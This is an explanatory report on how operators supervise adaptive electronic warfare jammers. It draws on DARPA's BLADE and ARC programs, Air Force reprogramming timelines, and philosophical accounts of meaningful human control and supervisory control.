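# The operator's role in adaptive electronic warfare: BLADE, ARC and supervision by intent

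## How jamming worked before adaptive systems, and what they changed

Electronic warfare is the military use of radio-frequency energy to sense, deny or protect use of the electromagnetic spectrum, the range of frequencies on which radars, radios and satellite navigation depend. Jamming, its best-known form, means transmitting so that a radar or radio receives false or unusable signals. For most of its history, jamming depended on people studying an enemy radar in advance, working out a response and storing it in the aircraft. Since about 2010, the US military has funded systems that do much of this work during the mission, on signals that nobody has studied beforehand. The most ambitious, which engineers call cognitive electronic warfare systems, characterise new signals, choose responses and learn from the results in flight.

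The operator, who supervises the system during the mission, may be an electronic warfare officer or a pilot. With a cognitive system, the operator no longer picks each response. People set goals and priorities (the intent) and limits (the constraints), such as a frequency the system must not jam, and the system chooses responses within them. This is supervision by intent. To judge how much control it leaves to people, we need to know what they did before.

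### Radars, radios and the three branches

A radar transmits pulses of radio energy and picks up the echoes that return from objects such as aircraft, while a radio receiver picks up what someone else transmits. Jammers exploit this difference. According to *Cognitive RF Systems* (Haigh, 2026), a radar jammer tries to confuse the returning echo, while a radio jammer overpowers the transmission. The radar's crew may then see an aircraft where there is none or lose the one they were following, and the radio's users hear noise. Engineers call any device that transmits an emitter, whether it is hostile, friendly or neutral.

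US doctrine divides electronic warfare into support, protection and attack, according to *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force. Support gathers the data that the other two branches need. Protection identifies threats and counters them with measures such as flares, or with tactics such as flying around the danger. Attack, which includes jamming, uses offensive means to neutralise a threat. One aircraft may do all three within a minute, as its receiver detects a radar, its pilot turns away and its jammer transmits.

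### The threat library

Britain's Chain Home of 1938, the first operational military radar, produced one kind of signal, fixed by its wiring at 25 pulses a second, each 20 microseconds long, in a band between 20 and 30 megahertz. Later radars could do far more, but for decades their circuitry still determined what they transmitted, and each type had a recognisable signature. Vedula and colleagues describe identifying a radar in those years as largely a memory game. A receiver swept the known bands for bursts of power and reduced each burst to a few numbers, such as average frequency, pulse repetition rate and pulse length. Skilled operators then looked for a match in tables of known radars, which intelligence analysts had compiled from earlier encounters. Computers later took over the comparison, using tables stored as files.

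Those files make up the threat library, the stored list of known emitters and the response that engineers have prepared for each. The US Air Force calls them mission data files. Weichel (2026), in *ACC command team gets inside look at Air Force’s EMSO wing*, describes them as digital libraries that let aircraft identify and counter threats in real time. A file can also include friendly emitters, so that the equipment can tell them from hostile ones. A file can express threats and responses only in the terms its designers built into it.

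In flight, the receiver measured a signal, and the equipment or the operator looked for a matching entry, which brought up a prepared response. *Realizing cognitive EW in a single VPX slot* (Couture, 2026) describes the operator's traditional job as selecting the right technique for the emitter in the area. The technique ran in a fixed sequence with little room to adapt, and there was no response to a waveform (the shape and timing of a transmitted signal) that nobody had seen before. Couture is a vice president at a company that sells the newer hardware and has a reason to criticize older systems, but RAND's researchers found the same weakness. The operator did make a choice in each engagement, but only among responses that other people had written, often months earlier.

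### How a new entry reaches the aircraft

When an enemy changes a radar, someone has to update the library, a process the military calls reprogramming. Air Combat Command's *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* divides the cycle into four steps: detect the threat's emissions, analyse their impact, reprogram the mission data files and field the changes. Vedula and colleagues divide the same cycle into eight stages.

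An aircraft or other collector must first record the signal, which requires the right sensor in the right place while the radar is on. Computers on board process the recording and identify the signals they can. Analysts examine the unidentified and misidentified signals and store their findings where other units can reach them. Other analysts then combine the available intelligence into a model of the emitter and enter it in a database. Engineers write the new library entry or, if that won't solve the problem, change the aircraft's own code. Testers check the result, and maintenance crews load it onto each aircraft.

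The RAND team asked the people responsible for each stage how long it took. Their answers date from about 2021.

| Stage | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Process it automatically | A few seconds | A few seconds | A few minutes |
| Analyse it | Real time if automatic, otherwise 1 hour | 1–4 days | 3 months |
| Share and store the findings | Minutes | 4 hours | 3 days |
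| Gather intelligence and model the emitter | Days | 1 month | 6 months, with new collection |
| Write a library entry | Within 1 week | 6 months | Never, for want of intelligence |
| Or change the aircraft's code | 6 months (F-16) | 6 months (F-35), 12 months (F-16) | 3 years (F-16) |
| Test the update | 9 months (F-16) | 6 months (F-35), 12 months (F-16) | 12 months (F-35), 24 months (F-16) |
| Load it onto the aircraft | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or never |

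These are practitioners' estimates; the researchers did not time anything themselves. The months in the testing row probably apply to changes in the aircraft's code, because the study elsewhere puts the testing of a library entry at hours. The best case, an emergency library update for a single known radar or jammer, still took weeks or months by the interviewees' estimates, and a typical code change took nearly two years. Some programmers told the researchers that they wrote library entries to trick the system into the right behaviour, because the proper fix to the code would come too late.

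The delays have several causes. Collection is hard to schedule because a radar's signals can't be recorded while the enemy keeps it switched off. The work is still mostly manual, there are too few specialists to do it, and updates have to wait for a limited number of test computers. Some aircraft have sensors that detect useful signals but no equipment to record them. In other cases, the contract leaves the data with the manufacturer, or classification rules keep it from the analysts. Speeding up one stage mostly lengthens the queue at the next. Experts interviewed by RAND thought basic automation might make the existing process at most ten times faster, which might cut months of work to days. RAND concluded that against radars that adapt during an engagement, updates have to arrive in real time or within a few minutes.

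The Air Force says it has since reduced these figures. *US Air Force says it's on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates* (Losey, 2024) reported that Colonel Josh Koslov, then commander of the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which does the reprogramming, had once called a three-hour update a "moonshot" but now thought it within reach. The wing had just run an exercise that began with an emergency request for new mission data against a complex new emitter, according to Air Combat Command's *Rapid Raven 24-1*. Koslov said afterwards that more than half of the wing's systems met the three-hour deadline. Breaking Defense calculated this as at least 35 of about 70 systems. By that outlet's description, the clock starts when the wing receives intelligence on the new threat, so the three hours exclude collection, which can take years.

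His successor, Colonel Larry Fenner, was more guarded. In September 2024 he said three hours was still a goal (DefenseScoop, 2024), and that December he told Air & Space Forces Magazine that no automation tool had yet convinced him. A year into his command he claimed to have halved the time for reprogramming waveforms in some cases, according to Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025). These are commanders' statements about their own unit, but they make it likely that, for some systems, the fastest updates now take hours instead of weeks when the intelligence is already available.

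### Why software breaks the method

The older method depends on the radar an aircraft meets in battle transmitting something close to what analysts recorded earlier. Software-defined radars and radios make that less likely, because software sets the characteristics that circuitry used to fix, and one set of hardware can produce a wide range of waveforms. Vedula and colleagues report that such a radar can switch waveforms within seconds or even from one pulse to the next. It can also generate waveforms that no one has recorded, including random ones that resemble noise. An enemy could use one set of waveforms in peacetime, when collectors are near, and keep another for war. Even a three-hour update, very fast by the standards of 2021, does not help against a radar that has changed again before the aircraft lands.

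RAND's researchers compare an older radar to a musical instrument with its own timbre, and a software-defined one to a synthesiser that can imitate the whole orchestra. Specialised sensors can sometimes find traces of a software-defined radar's hardware in its signal, but turning those traces into an update often takes months or years, if it is possible at all. Some of the new waveforms are also hard to distinguish from commercial communications, so a mistaken identification could leave the aircraft exposed or cause the jammer to disrupt a neutral user.

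Radios posed the same difficulty. Troops traditionally had to record an enemy waveform and take it back to a laboratory for analysis, according to Defense One's *DARPA's 'smart jammer' to throw enemy off balance* (2011). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, set out to move that analysis into the field with two programs, BLADE against radios and ARC against radars.

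Vedula and colleagues distinguish adaptive from cognitive electronic warfare. In their usage, an adaptive system replaces the simple lookup with a large decision tree, written by people before the flight, that anticipates how a known signal might vary. It can handle a partial match but is only as good as its written logic. A cognitive system goes further and learns during use, so it can deal with emitters for which nobody wrote a rule. Other writers distinguish the two less sharply. The full names of both BLADE and ARC include the word "adaptive", although both programs aimed at new threats.

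### The adaptive loop

The newer systems do in flight a version of what the reprogramming cycle does on the ground. DARPA lists four tasks for ARC, counting devising a signal and transmitting it as one. Splitting that task in two gives a five-step loop and shows where a person might still be asked to decide.

The system first isolates the unknown signal from the hostile, friendly and neutral signals around it. Under the older method, the receiver set aside signals it could not match, and analysts went through the recordings after the flight.

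Next it infers what the signal is for and how much danger it poses. It can do this from behaviour without knowing the emitter's make, since a radar that suddenly switches on, changes its waveform and holds its beam on a moving aircraft is probably a threat. This step replaces the work of analysts, who characterised emitters and judged the effect of a change.

When an adaptive system chooses a response, it does the work of both the engineers who used to prepare countermeasures on the ground and the operator who selected one in the air months later.

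Then the system transmits without the operator starting the jammer, unless the designers keep that step as an approval. A maintenance crew no longer loads an update, because the new response goes straight to the transmitter.

Last, the system assesses whether the jamming is working. It has no access to the enemy's screen, so it infers the effect from changes in the emitter's observed behaviour, a process known as effectiveness assessment. DARPA calls this battle damage assessment. On the ground, engineers test a waveform, measure how far it disrupts or denies the target, and refine it before it is used in flight. In the loop, the system compares the expected effect with the observed one and repeats the cycle. Some systems also learn in flight, using the results to change their own models.

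Haigh, who has spent three decades building such systems for defence companies and other firms, says the in-mission part of this work happens in seconds or less, and many individual decisions in milliseconds or less. The system may control more than a thousand settings on one transceiver. No operator could go back to selecting techniques by hand at that pace, which is the practical reason for having people state intent and constraints instead.

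The older method is still in use. Koslov said in 2024 that equipment able to decide and act on its own at the front was still a few years off, and Breaking Defense pointed to two obstacles: retraining the algorithms takes more computing power than a pod under a wing can hold, and a single pod may not catch enough examples of a strange signal to analyse it. According to Weichel, airmen of the 350th were still validating mission data files in March 2026. Vedula and colleagues stress that cognitive systems themselves need training on library data and work far better when supported by good intelligence.

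### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. Suppose a jammer detects an unfamiliar radar that has fixed its beam on the aircraft. The jammer works out a response and shows it to the electronic warfare officer, but doesn't transmit until the officer approves.

With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. Suppose an unfamiliar radio network comes up during a raid and the system starts to jam it at once. The officer sees this on a display, recognises the network as an allied unit's and orders the system to stop. If the officer had been busy with something else, the jamming would have continued. With a human in the loop, the system would not have started jamming without the officer's approval.

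Writers do not always keep to these meanings. Vedula and colleagues describe adaptive systems as following "preprogrammed human-in-the-loop rules", and also as a way to take humans out of the reprogramming loop for simple variations in a signal. Both descriptions make sense if the human's part is to write the rules before take-off. But a jammer that follows such rules without pausing for approval has no human in the loop in the stricter sense.

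## What the BLADE and ARC documents say about the operator

DARPA started BLADE in 2010 and ARC in 2012, and it kept most of the documents from the public. Only people with secret clearances could attend its first BLADE briefing for companies (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *DARPA pursues electronic warfare machine learning technology*, 2010). The first ARC briefings were also classified (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *DARPA to brief industry July 10 on electronic warfare program*, 2012). The public record consists of contract notices, budget entries, short web pages, press releases and interviews, which Breaking Defense called the tip of an iceberg, and it hardly mentions people. The fullest statement about the operator is one sentence and a few listed requirements in a trade magazine's account of the ARC solicitation.

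### BLADE, from solicitation to flight test

DARPA opened BLADE on 9 July 2010 with a broad agency announcement, an open call for research proposals. Military & Aerospace Electronics listed the intended targets as battlefield radios, command networks, and the mobile phones and other radio triggers that set off improvised bombs. Some of these adjust automatically when their signal degrades. DARPA wanted equipment that would learn to jam new threats in the field, without waiting for a laboratory. It planned four years of work in three stages. Contractors would first develop the algorithms, then a system that ran in real time, and finally a networked prototype that performed better as more jammers joined.

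The first contract followed on 29 December 2010. DARPA (2011) listed its value as $8,372,580 but entered "BLADE Phase 1" in place of the contractor's name. AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and electronics, identified the contractor as BAE Systems in *BAE Wins Adaptive Electronic Warfare Contract*. Lockheed Martin also held a contract, which DARPA extended by $17,784,829, according to AFCEA's *DARPA Awards Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare Contract*.

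BLADE ran longer than planned. Defense One expected it to finish in 2012, and the four years in the solicitation would have ended around 2014. DARPA's yearly budget justification to Congress, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015), attributed part of a lower request for fiscal 2016 to the program's completion. The flight demonstration took place in February 2016, several months into that fiscal year.

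Most of the public detail about the flight comes from a Lockheed Martin press release, which RF Globalnet republished as *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (2016). Engineers from Lockheed Martin and its subcontractor Raytheon flew for several hours in a modified Piper Navajo, a small propeller aircraft, at a government test site. BLADE's software ran on Silencer, a Raytheon electronic warfare system. The test signals included military radios, mobile phones and specialised datalinks. Lockheed Martin says the system sensed, characterised and jammed adaptive communications in various tactical scenarios while more than 25 people from several government organisations watched.

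Paul Tilghman, who by then managed both programs for DARPA, told Defense News that the test was demanding because his team used a broad variety of communications systems and "deprived the EW system of really knowing anything" about them beforehand. The interview also appeared as Defence Industries' *Pentagon Looks To Adaptive EW Systems To Thwart Future Adversaries* (2016). Tilghman called the test successful but would not give the success rate or name the service that was to take over the technology.

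The flight is fair evidence that the adaptive loop can work on unfamiliar radios at least some of the time. It provides almost no evidence about operators, because the people on board were the contractors' own staff and Lockheed Martin did not explain whether they approved each response or only watched the instruments. DARPA lists the program as complete on its web page, *BLADE*.

### ARC, from solicitation to planned flights

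DARPA issued the ARC solicitation in July 2012, with Yiftach Eisenberg, BLADE's first manager, in charge. The detailed public account is Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA issues solicitation for EW program to counter digitally programmable adaptive radar* (2012). DARPA was most interested in phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can use the same equipment to search for aircraft, track them and follow missiles. The magazine described a five-year program, but the three stages it listed add up to six years. It also gave the first stage as 30 months, whereas an official notice, DARPA (2012), soon lengthened Phase 1 from 15 months to 18. These discrepancies are small, but they are a reason not to rely too heavily on the article's exact wording, which is also the source for what ARC required of operators.

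Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to develop advanced electronic warfare (EW)* (2016) lists six organisations that worked on the first phase of ARC: BAE Systems, Leidos, Vadum, Helios Remote Sensing Systems, Michigan Tech Research Institute, and Systems and Technology Research. It values BAE's March 2013 contract at $36.7 million for that phase alone, but BAE Systems' *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016) gives a total of $35.5 million for all the company's ARC work. The larger figure may have been a ceiling that included later phases.

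The early tests took place offline. During fiscal 2014, DARPA reported, the contractors showed that their software could analyse unanticipated or ambiguous radar signals, and they assessed countermeasures from observable changes in those signals. In December 2014, BAE Systems announced its selection for Phase 2, in which it would build a prototype (*New Intelligent EW System to Counter Evolving Radar Threats*, 2014). BAE's engineers put the algorithms into an electronic warfare payload and ran thousands of tests against simulators of advanced radars, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. Engineers call this hardware-in-the-loop testing because real equipment works against simulated radars, and the term does not imply that a human is in the loop.

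By the end of fiscal 2016, the contractors had ARC's main algorithms running in real time on electronic warfare systems supplied by the future military users. DARPA reported in its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) that the prototypes worked against unanticipated or ambiguous radar signals in the laboratory. The agency planned to hold open-air tests in fiscal 2018 and then deliver the technology to the services. Its spending on ARC was to fall from $19.5 million in fiscal 2017 to $4.2 million in fiscal 2018, as one would expect of a program near its end.

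BAE and a team of Leidos and Harris were still competing in 2016. Tilghman told Defense News that the planned flight would test their systems against radars missing from the "playbook", his word for responses people had prepared in advance. In a later interview, AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare*, he said testing had moved outside the laboratory and predicted the technology would be available in five to ten years, but he would not discuss schedules or test methods. The firmest public result for ARC is therefore its fiscal 2016 laboratory demonstration.

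It is also unclear which aircraft would carry ARC, and that affects who the operator would be. In 2015 DARPA planned to hand the technology to "the Joint Program Office" without naming an aircraft. The F-35 is a reasonable guess, because the office that runs the F-35 program goes by that name and BAE Systems mentioned fifth-generation fighters, which include the F-35. By 2017 DARPA had widened the plan to airborne electronic warfare systems of the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps.

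An F-35 has a single seat, so its pilot would have to supervise the jamming while flying. The Navy's EA-18G Growler carries electronic warfare officers. According to The National Interest, officers on the Growler and the older EA-6B Prowler could already analyse an unfamiliar waveform in flight and sometimes work out how to jam it themselves. ARC would automate that work, but in a single-seat fighter it would more likely give the pilot a new task.

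### What the record has people doing

The table lists what the public accounts of the two programs have people doing. The budget row covers ARC alone.

| Source | Program | Part given to people |
|---|---|---|
| Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2010 | BLADE | Laboratory technicians, whose work the system would take over |
| Defense One, 2011 | BLADE | Users who receive alerts; specialists who can choose to record and analyse signals only |
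| Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2012 | ARC | Operators who "command and receive feedback from the system"; both autonomous and human-in-the-loop operation; analysis after the mission |
| DARPA budget entries, 2015 and 2017 | ARC | None |
| DARPA program pages for BLADE and ARC | Both | None |
| RF Globalnet, 2016 | BLADE | Company engineers on board, with no description of their role during jamming |
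| AFCEA interview with Tilghman | Both | People "in the loop" as the military's usual practice; autonomy acceptable within a "constrained profile" |

Only the 2012 account of ARC's solicitation makes the operator's role a requirement, and it leaves that role vague. To "command" a jammer could mean naming the radar to deny, ranking several threats or just switching the equipment on. DARPA also wanted the system to "support autonomous and human-in-the-loop operation". An engineer would read this as requiring the equipment to be capable of both, so a jammer could meet the requirement even if it were used only in autonomous mode.

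Not everyone uses the term "human in the loop" strictly. AFCEA described the military's usual practice as having a person in the loop "to step in if AI makes a mistake", but a person who only steps in afterwards is on the loop. The published requirement does not rule out that DARPA used the term as loosely in 2012, in which case ARC's supervised mode might have let the system jam first and left the operator to object.

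Military & Aerospace Electronics listed real-time feedback on countermeasure effectiveness among the requirements. The algorithm needs this information to adjust its response, and the sentence about operators makes it likely that they were to receive it too, so they would know whether the jamming seemed to be working. The magazine mentioned no requirement that the system explain why it had classed a signal as a threat or chosen one response over another.

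Military & Aerospace Electronics repeated a 2012 sentence about ARC's operators in a later article about new contractors, and again in 2016, nearly word for word. Because these are copies of a single description, they don't confirm that the requirement remained in place through four years of development or that the prototypes met it.

DARPA's budget entries for ARC do not mention operators, although elsewhere in the 2015 justification DARPA described "man-in-the-loop control" of unattended ground sensors in a program called ADAPT. In the ARC entry, the system itself learns the radar's behaviour and is then to "choose and implement an appropriate countermeasure strategy".

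This omission proves little about how ARC worked, because a budget entry is written to justify funding and human control was not new. The accomplishments DARPA listed for fiscal 2014 and 2016 are more informative. They include progress on signal analysis, software, radar models, security and arrangements with future users, but no test of whether an operator could direct the system, understand its feedback or stop it. The contractors may have run such tests without publishing them, but the public record contains only a requirement for operator command and no evidence that anyone tested it.

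In its 2015 entry, DARPA listed "system probing" among the ways ARC would learn a radar's behaviour, but did not explain the term. It presumably means doing something to the radar and watching how it reacts. If so, some of the learning involves transmitting, and an operator who wanted the aircraft to stay silent would need authority over the learning as well as the final response. DARPA left the phrase out in 2017, which may reflect a change in the system or only in the wording.

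Defense One reported that BLADE's software would alert users to sudden changes, and that DARPA also wanted electronic warfare specialists to have the option of recording and analysing an enemy's transmissions without jamming them. That option comes close to a choice of purpose, since a commander may value listening to the enemy more than silencing him. Engadget nevertheless reported in *DARPA awards BAE $8.4 million for BLADE wireless jamming initiative* that the system would work "without human involvement".

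According to the contract announcement from AFCEA, BLADE was to let equipment "automatically learn to jam new radio frequency threats in the field". "Automatically" describes the learning. The announcement leaves open whether a person in the field would still decide when and whom to jam.

### Autonomy within a "constrained profile"

Tilghman was more explicit about autonomy than any program document. When AFCEA raised the military's custom of keeping a person in the loop, he replied, "Within the right constrained profile, yes, you can have autonomy in our EW systems." He argued in part that jamming errors are easy to correct. His reply is the closest any official statement about the two programs comes to supervision by intent, since it implies that people set limits and the system acts freely within them.

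He did not say what the profile would contain, though it might list frequencies, places, types of emitter or periods of time. Nor did he say who would write it, whether an operator could change it in flight, or whether the equipment could transmit outside it. The last question matters because a limit built into the transmitter holds even when the software misjudges a signal, which can defeat a limit that the software has to interpret.

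Tilghman was also speaking as a research manager about what he thought acceptable, and he could not set the services' policy. He told the same interviewer that many people had at first called artificial intelligence for electronic warfare impossible or unnecessary, and that the remaining hurdles might be more cultural than technological. He was arguing for his field to a doubtful military, which is a good reason not to treat his answer as a specification.

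How tightly a profile limits the system depends partly on whether the system selects from countermeasures that people have already reviewed or makes new ones. Officials described both. iHLS's *DARPA's Plan To Counter Radar With AI* quotes Arati Prabhakar, DARPA's director at the time, as saying the system would "on-the-fly create a new jamming profile". (She used "profile" to mean a recipe for jamming, whereas Tilghman used it to mean a set of limits.) Tilghman told AFCEA that such systems "devise a countermeasure", and DARPA's ARC page used the word "synthesize". In its budget entries, DARPA wrote that ARC would "generate" countermeasures and, in the next sentence, that it would "choose" a countermeasure strategy.

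In the 2016 interview republished by Defence Industries, Josh Niedzwiecki, a director at BAE Systems, described a process closer to selection, in which an optimisation algorithm compares a new signal with what it has learned before and chooses which techniques to apply. If they work, the system stores the result for next time. His example was an aircraft protecting its own communications from a jammer, so his description may not apply to ARC or BLADE.

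These statements are compatible if the system first picks a general type of response and then generates the details to fit the signal it detects. This is an inference that no program document confirms. If it is right, people could review and approve the types before take-off, but nobody would have seen the exact signal that the aircraft transmits. With the older threat library, engineers had prepared that signal as well. If the system only selected finished countermeasures, people would still have written every option, but the operator would no longer choose among them. If it invented its responses entirely, people would have decided only the profile beforehand.

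### "Milliseconds" and "mission intent"

Neither program's documents support the claim that it responded in milliseconds. Lockheed Martin said that BLADE detected, characterised and countered threats "in minutes, not months", where the months referred to the old laboratory process, but it published no measured time. DARPA asked for jamming at "tactically-relevant timescales" in its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014), but gave no specific time. For ARC, Military & Aerospace Electronics wrote "near real-time" and DARPA wrote "real-time", but neither gave a number.

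Haigh says many individual decisions take milliseconds or less, but that figure describes cognitive systems in general and is compatible with Lockheed Martin's. A jammer might make thousands of very fast adjustments and still need minutes to work out how to deny an unfamiliar radio. A system that takes minutes over a new emitter leaves the operator time to approve its first response. If the whole cycle took milliseconds, the operator could not approve each response, and the human-in-the-loop mode that ARC was supposed to have would make little sense against a new radar.

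The phrase "mission intent" is also a later interpretation. Neither DARPA nor its contractors used it in the solicitation accounts, the budget entries for ARC, the program pages or the interviews. DARPA came closest on the ARC page, where it wrote that the system would transmit signals "to achieve a desired effect on the threat radar". It did not specify who decides which effect is desired. That could be the operator during the mission, a planner the day before or an engineer who built one standard aim into the software.

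Some of the confusion may come from RF Machine Learning Systems, a separate DARPA program that Tilghman also managed. Aviation Today's *Cognitive Electronic Warfare* reported that DARPA promised "goal-driven" radio systems from that program, and a reader could easily transfer the phrase to BLADE or ARC.

The later reading is still sensible. When a system works out its own responses, the most useful things left for operators to command are goals, priorities and limits. Tilghman's constrained profile and BLADE's option to listen without jamming both fit this reading. But the same documents would also fit an aircraft in which planners load all the limits before take-off and the pilot has only an on-off switch, and the public record doesn't show which of the two DARPA built.

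### What is not public

In their public accounts of BLADE and ARC, DARPA and its contractors do not describe the operator's display or controls. They do not say which mode ARC starts in, who may switch it between autonomous and supervised operation, or whether that person can do so in flight. They also do not explain what the supervised mode does when an operator is too busy to answer. It might take no action, or it might go ahead after a set time, and those would be very different kinds of supervision.

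Some of this secrecy has an obvious military reason, because an enemy who knew which frequencies a jammer must not jam could move his radios there. That justifies hiding the contents of a constrained profile, but it is harder to see why it would justify hiding who has authority to change one.

The number of jammers one person would supervise is also unknown. DARPA wanted BLADE to work as a network, and ARC to counter several threats at once and operate across several aircraft. One officer might therefore supervise equipment on aircraft they are not aboard, against more radars than anyone could consider individually.

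Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that ARC had to store new knowledge and countermeasures so that people could download and analyse them after the mission. Analysts on the ground would then see for the first time the responses the system had developed in the air. The magazine did not report whether the analysts had to approve those responses before the aircraft could use them again.

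## What would make supervision by intent real control

DARPA wanted ARC's operator to command the system, but the published record doesn't show what a command would change. Holding the role of controller gives people only nominal control unless their decisions shape and limit what the system does.

Suppose two electronic warfare officers of the same rank sit at identical consoles on two aircraft. Each changes the priority from silencing an enemy radio network to listening to it. The first officer's jammer stops transmitting on that network. The second officer's jammer continues because its software weighs the new priority against the safety of the aircraft and still scores the old plan higher, so only the first officer controls the jamming.

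Control can also be real in one respect and nominal in another. For example, an officer may be able to stop the jammer from transmitting on a rescue frequency but have no say in which radar it attacks.

### Presence in the loop is not enough

The modern debate about control developed around weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Campaigners and many governments want such weapons to stay under "meaningful human control", so that people remain responsible for the use of lethal force. Amoroso and Tamburrini note in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* that even supporters of this requirement have not agreed on what it entails.

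In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a philosophical account of control intended for weapons and other systems, such as self-driving cars. They first argue that being in the loop does not by itself put a person in control. The person may influence some parts of a process but not the morally important ones. The person may also have too little information or too few options, like someone who only presses a button when a light comes on, or may misjudge what the equipment can do. An officer who approves forty jamming responses an hour because each arrives with a green label is in the loop but adds almost nothing to the decisions.

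### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, in which people control an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see good reason to run into the street and help a stranger, yet stay indoors. The person's own mind causes this behaviour but does not respond to the reason for helping. Likewise, people can cause a machine to act by switching it on without controlling it in the sense that matters for responsibility.

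They derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control from this theory, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts. Tracing means that the system's actions can be traced back to a person who properly understands it.

Tracking concerns what the system would do in different circumstances. A jammer that detects an unfamiliar radio network should treat it as neutral if it belongs to an ambulance service and as hostile if it belongs to an enemy headquarters. It should also leave the headquarters alone if the commander has good reason to do so. A mission without mistakes does not prove that a jammer meets this condition, because the jammer may never have encountered a case that would have exposed a failure.

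The paper illustrates the danger with an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so the classifier learned to look for snow and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A jammer could make the same kind of mistake if every civilian signal in its training data happened to be weak. It could learn to spare weak signals, and would then jam a civilian transmitter when it flew close enough to receive a strong signal.

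Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require the response to be demonstrable and verifiable. Even if a system follows its commander's reasons, it does not meet this requirement unless someone has shown that it follows them.

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons a system must follow, so a system can meet it by following those of designers, planners or legislators, even when it does not follow the operator's. A jammer whose planners loaded every limit before take-off may therefore be under human control even though the pilot has very little control over it. Meeting the condition does not make a system good, either, since a commander who deliberately uses a jammer to cut off a hospital still controls it.

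Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. They need not be present when the system acts. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car but is still responsible for the crash because of the earlier decision to drink. By the same reasoning, a planner who loads careless limits can be responsible for what the jammer does the next day.

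At least one person must meet the whole condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a machine's limits but leave the moral decisions to commanders, who accept that duty but overestimate the machine. The result is a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm that occurs.

Their discussion of collision-avoidance systems in airliners suggests how to prevent this. In a split-second emergency, the pilot normally defers to the system but can override it. The pilot therefore has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the equipment will allow them to do what they ought to do. Designers have a duty to make that check possible. For an electronic warfare officer, the duty to check would include finding out before take-off how to silence the jammer and how long it takes to respond.

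### What a supervisor does

Neither condition describes the operator's daily work, which engineers have studied since the 1960s as supervisory control. In the strict sense defined by Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop. This means the computer acts, senses the result and acts again without waiting for a person. In a looser sense, the term also covers a computer that turns an operator's commands into detailed actions without reacting to the result. A cognitive jammer's adaptive loop fits the strict definition.

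In Sheridan and Hennessy's cycle, the supervisor's work has five parts: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. With a jammer, planning means deciding what to deny and what to protect, and instructing means giving the system those goals and limits. The officer monitors the jamming during the flight and intervenes if it goes wrong. The supervisor does the learning in this cycle, but a cognitive jammer may also learn, and may do so in mid-flight, long before the officer has time to study what happened.

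Sheridan and Hennessy accept that no supervisor of a complex system can be aware of everything in it. Ideally, the equipment would provide exactly the information needed for a decision, in a form that people can understand. It would alert the supervisor to failures and suggest possible actions, or at least show their likely results.

They also warn that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. They cite Wood (1982), who found that relative novices might hand a task to an algorithm despite ready evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves. An officer with that bias could have a good override and never use it.

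Supervising a machine is not necessarily easier than operating one. The abstract of an IEEE AESS lecture, *Cognitive Electronic Warfare (EW) as a Training Aid*, predicts that cognitive systems will move people to higher-level functions and perhaps increase the need for highly skilled staff. But this prediction is about jobs, and a skilled person in a senior role may still have only nominal control.

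### Five tests

Tracking and tracing set a standard for control, and the supervisor's five tasks are how people might meet it. The tests below combine the two and apply them to a jammer. Neither source contains the tests in this form, and they could be divided differently.

| Test | What has to be true | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | When people change the goals or priorities, the jamming changes as they meant it to | Tracking of reasons; instructing |
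| Constraints | The limits hold in the world, for real emitters and real users of the spectrum | Tracking of facts and reasons; planning |
| Timing | A person can stop or redirect the jamming before serious harm occurs | Intervening |
| Knowledge | That person knows enough to tell when to intervene | Monitoring; tracing |
| Answerability | Someone understood the system, had real influence over its use and can answer for the result | Tracing |

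Engineers could test whether the operator's priorities control the jamming by running one scenario twice with different priorities. If the jamming stays the same, or changes in a way nobody wanted, the setting gives the operator no control over it. Constraints need to be checked from outside the software, because a jammer's log may record that it avoided a protected frequency when its signal spilled over into that frequency, or that it spared all friendly units when it mistook one for an enemy.

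An officer must be able both to recognise a mistake and to stop it in time, so a fast off switch is not enough by itself. How quickly the officer must act depends on the harm. A ten-second delay may be acceptable when the system is jamming a music station but far too long when it is jamming a pilot's call to a rescue helicopter.

The test requires the answerable person to have influence, because an organisation can hold someone responsible who had little. In March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in autonomous mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* recounts that the safety driver was allegedly streaming television at the time, and that US investigators found failings by both the driver and Uber. The driver was later charged with negligent manslaughter. The charge may have been fair, but the case shows how blame can fall on the person nearest the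 controls when several parties contributed to a death. *Humanity in War* raises the same problem for partly automated weapons, asking whether a person in the loop should be as accountable as the user of a conventional weapon if they have less influence.

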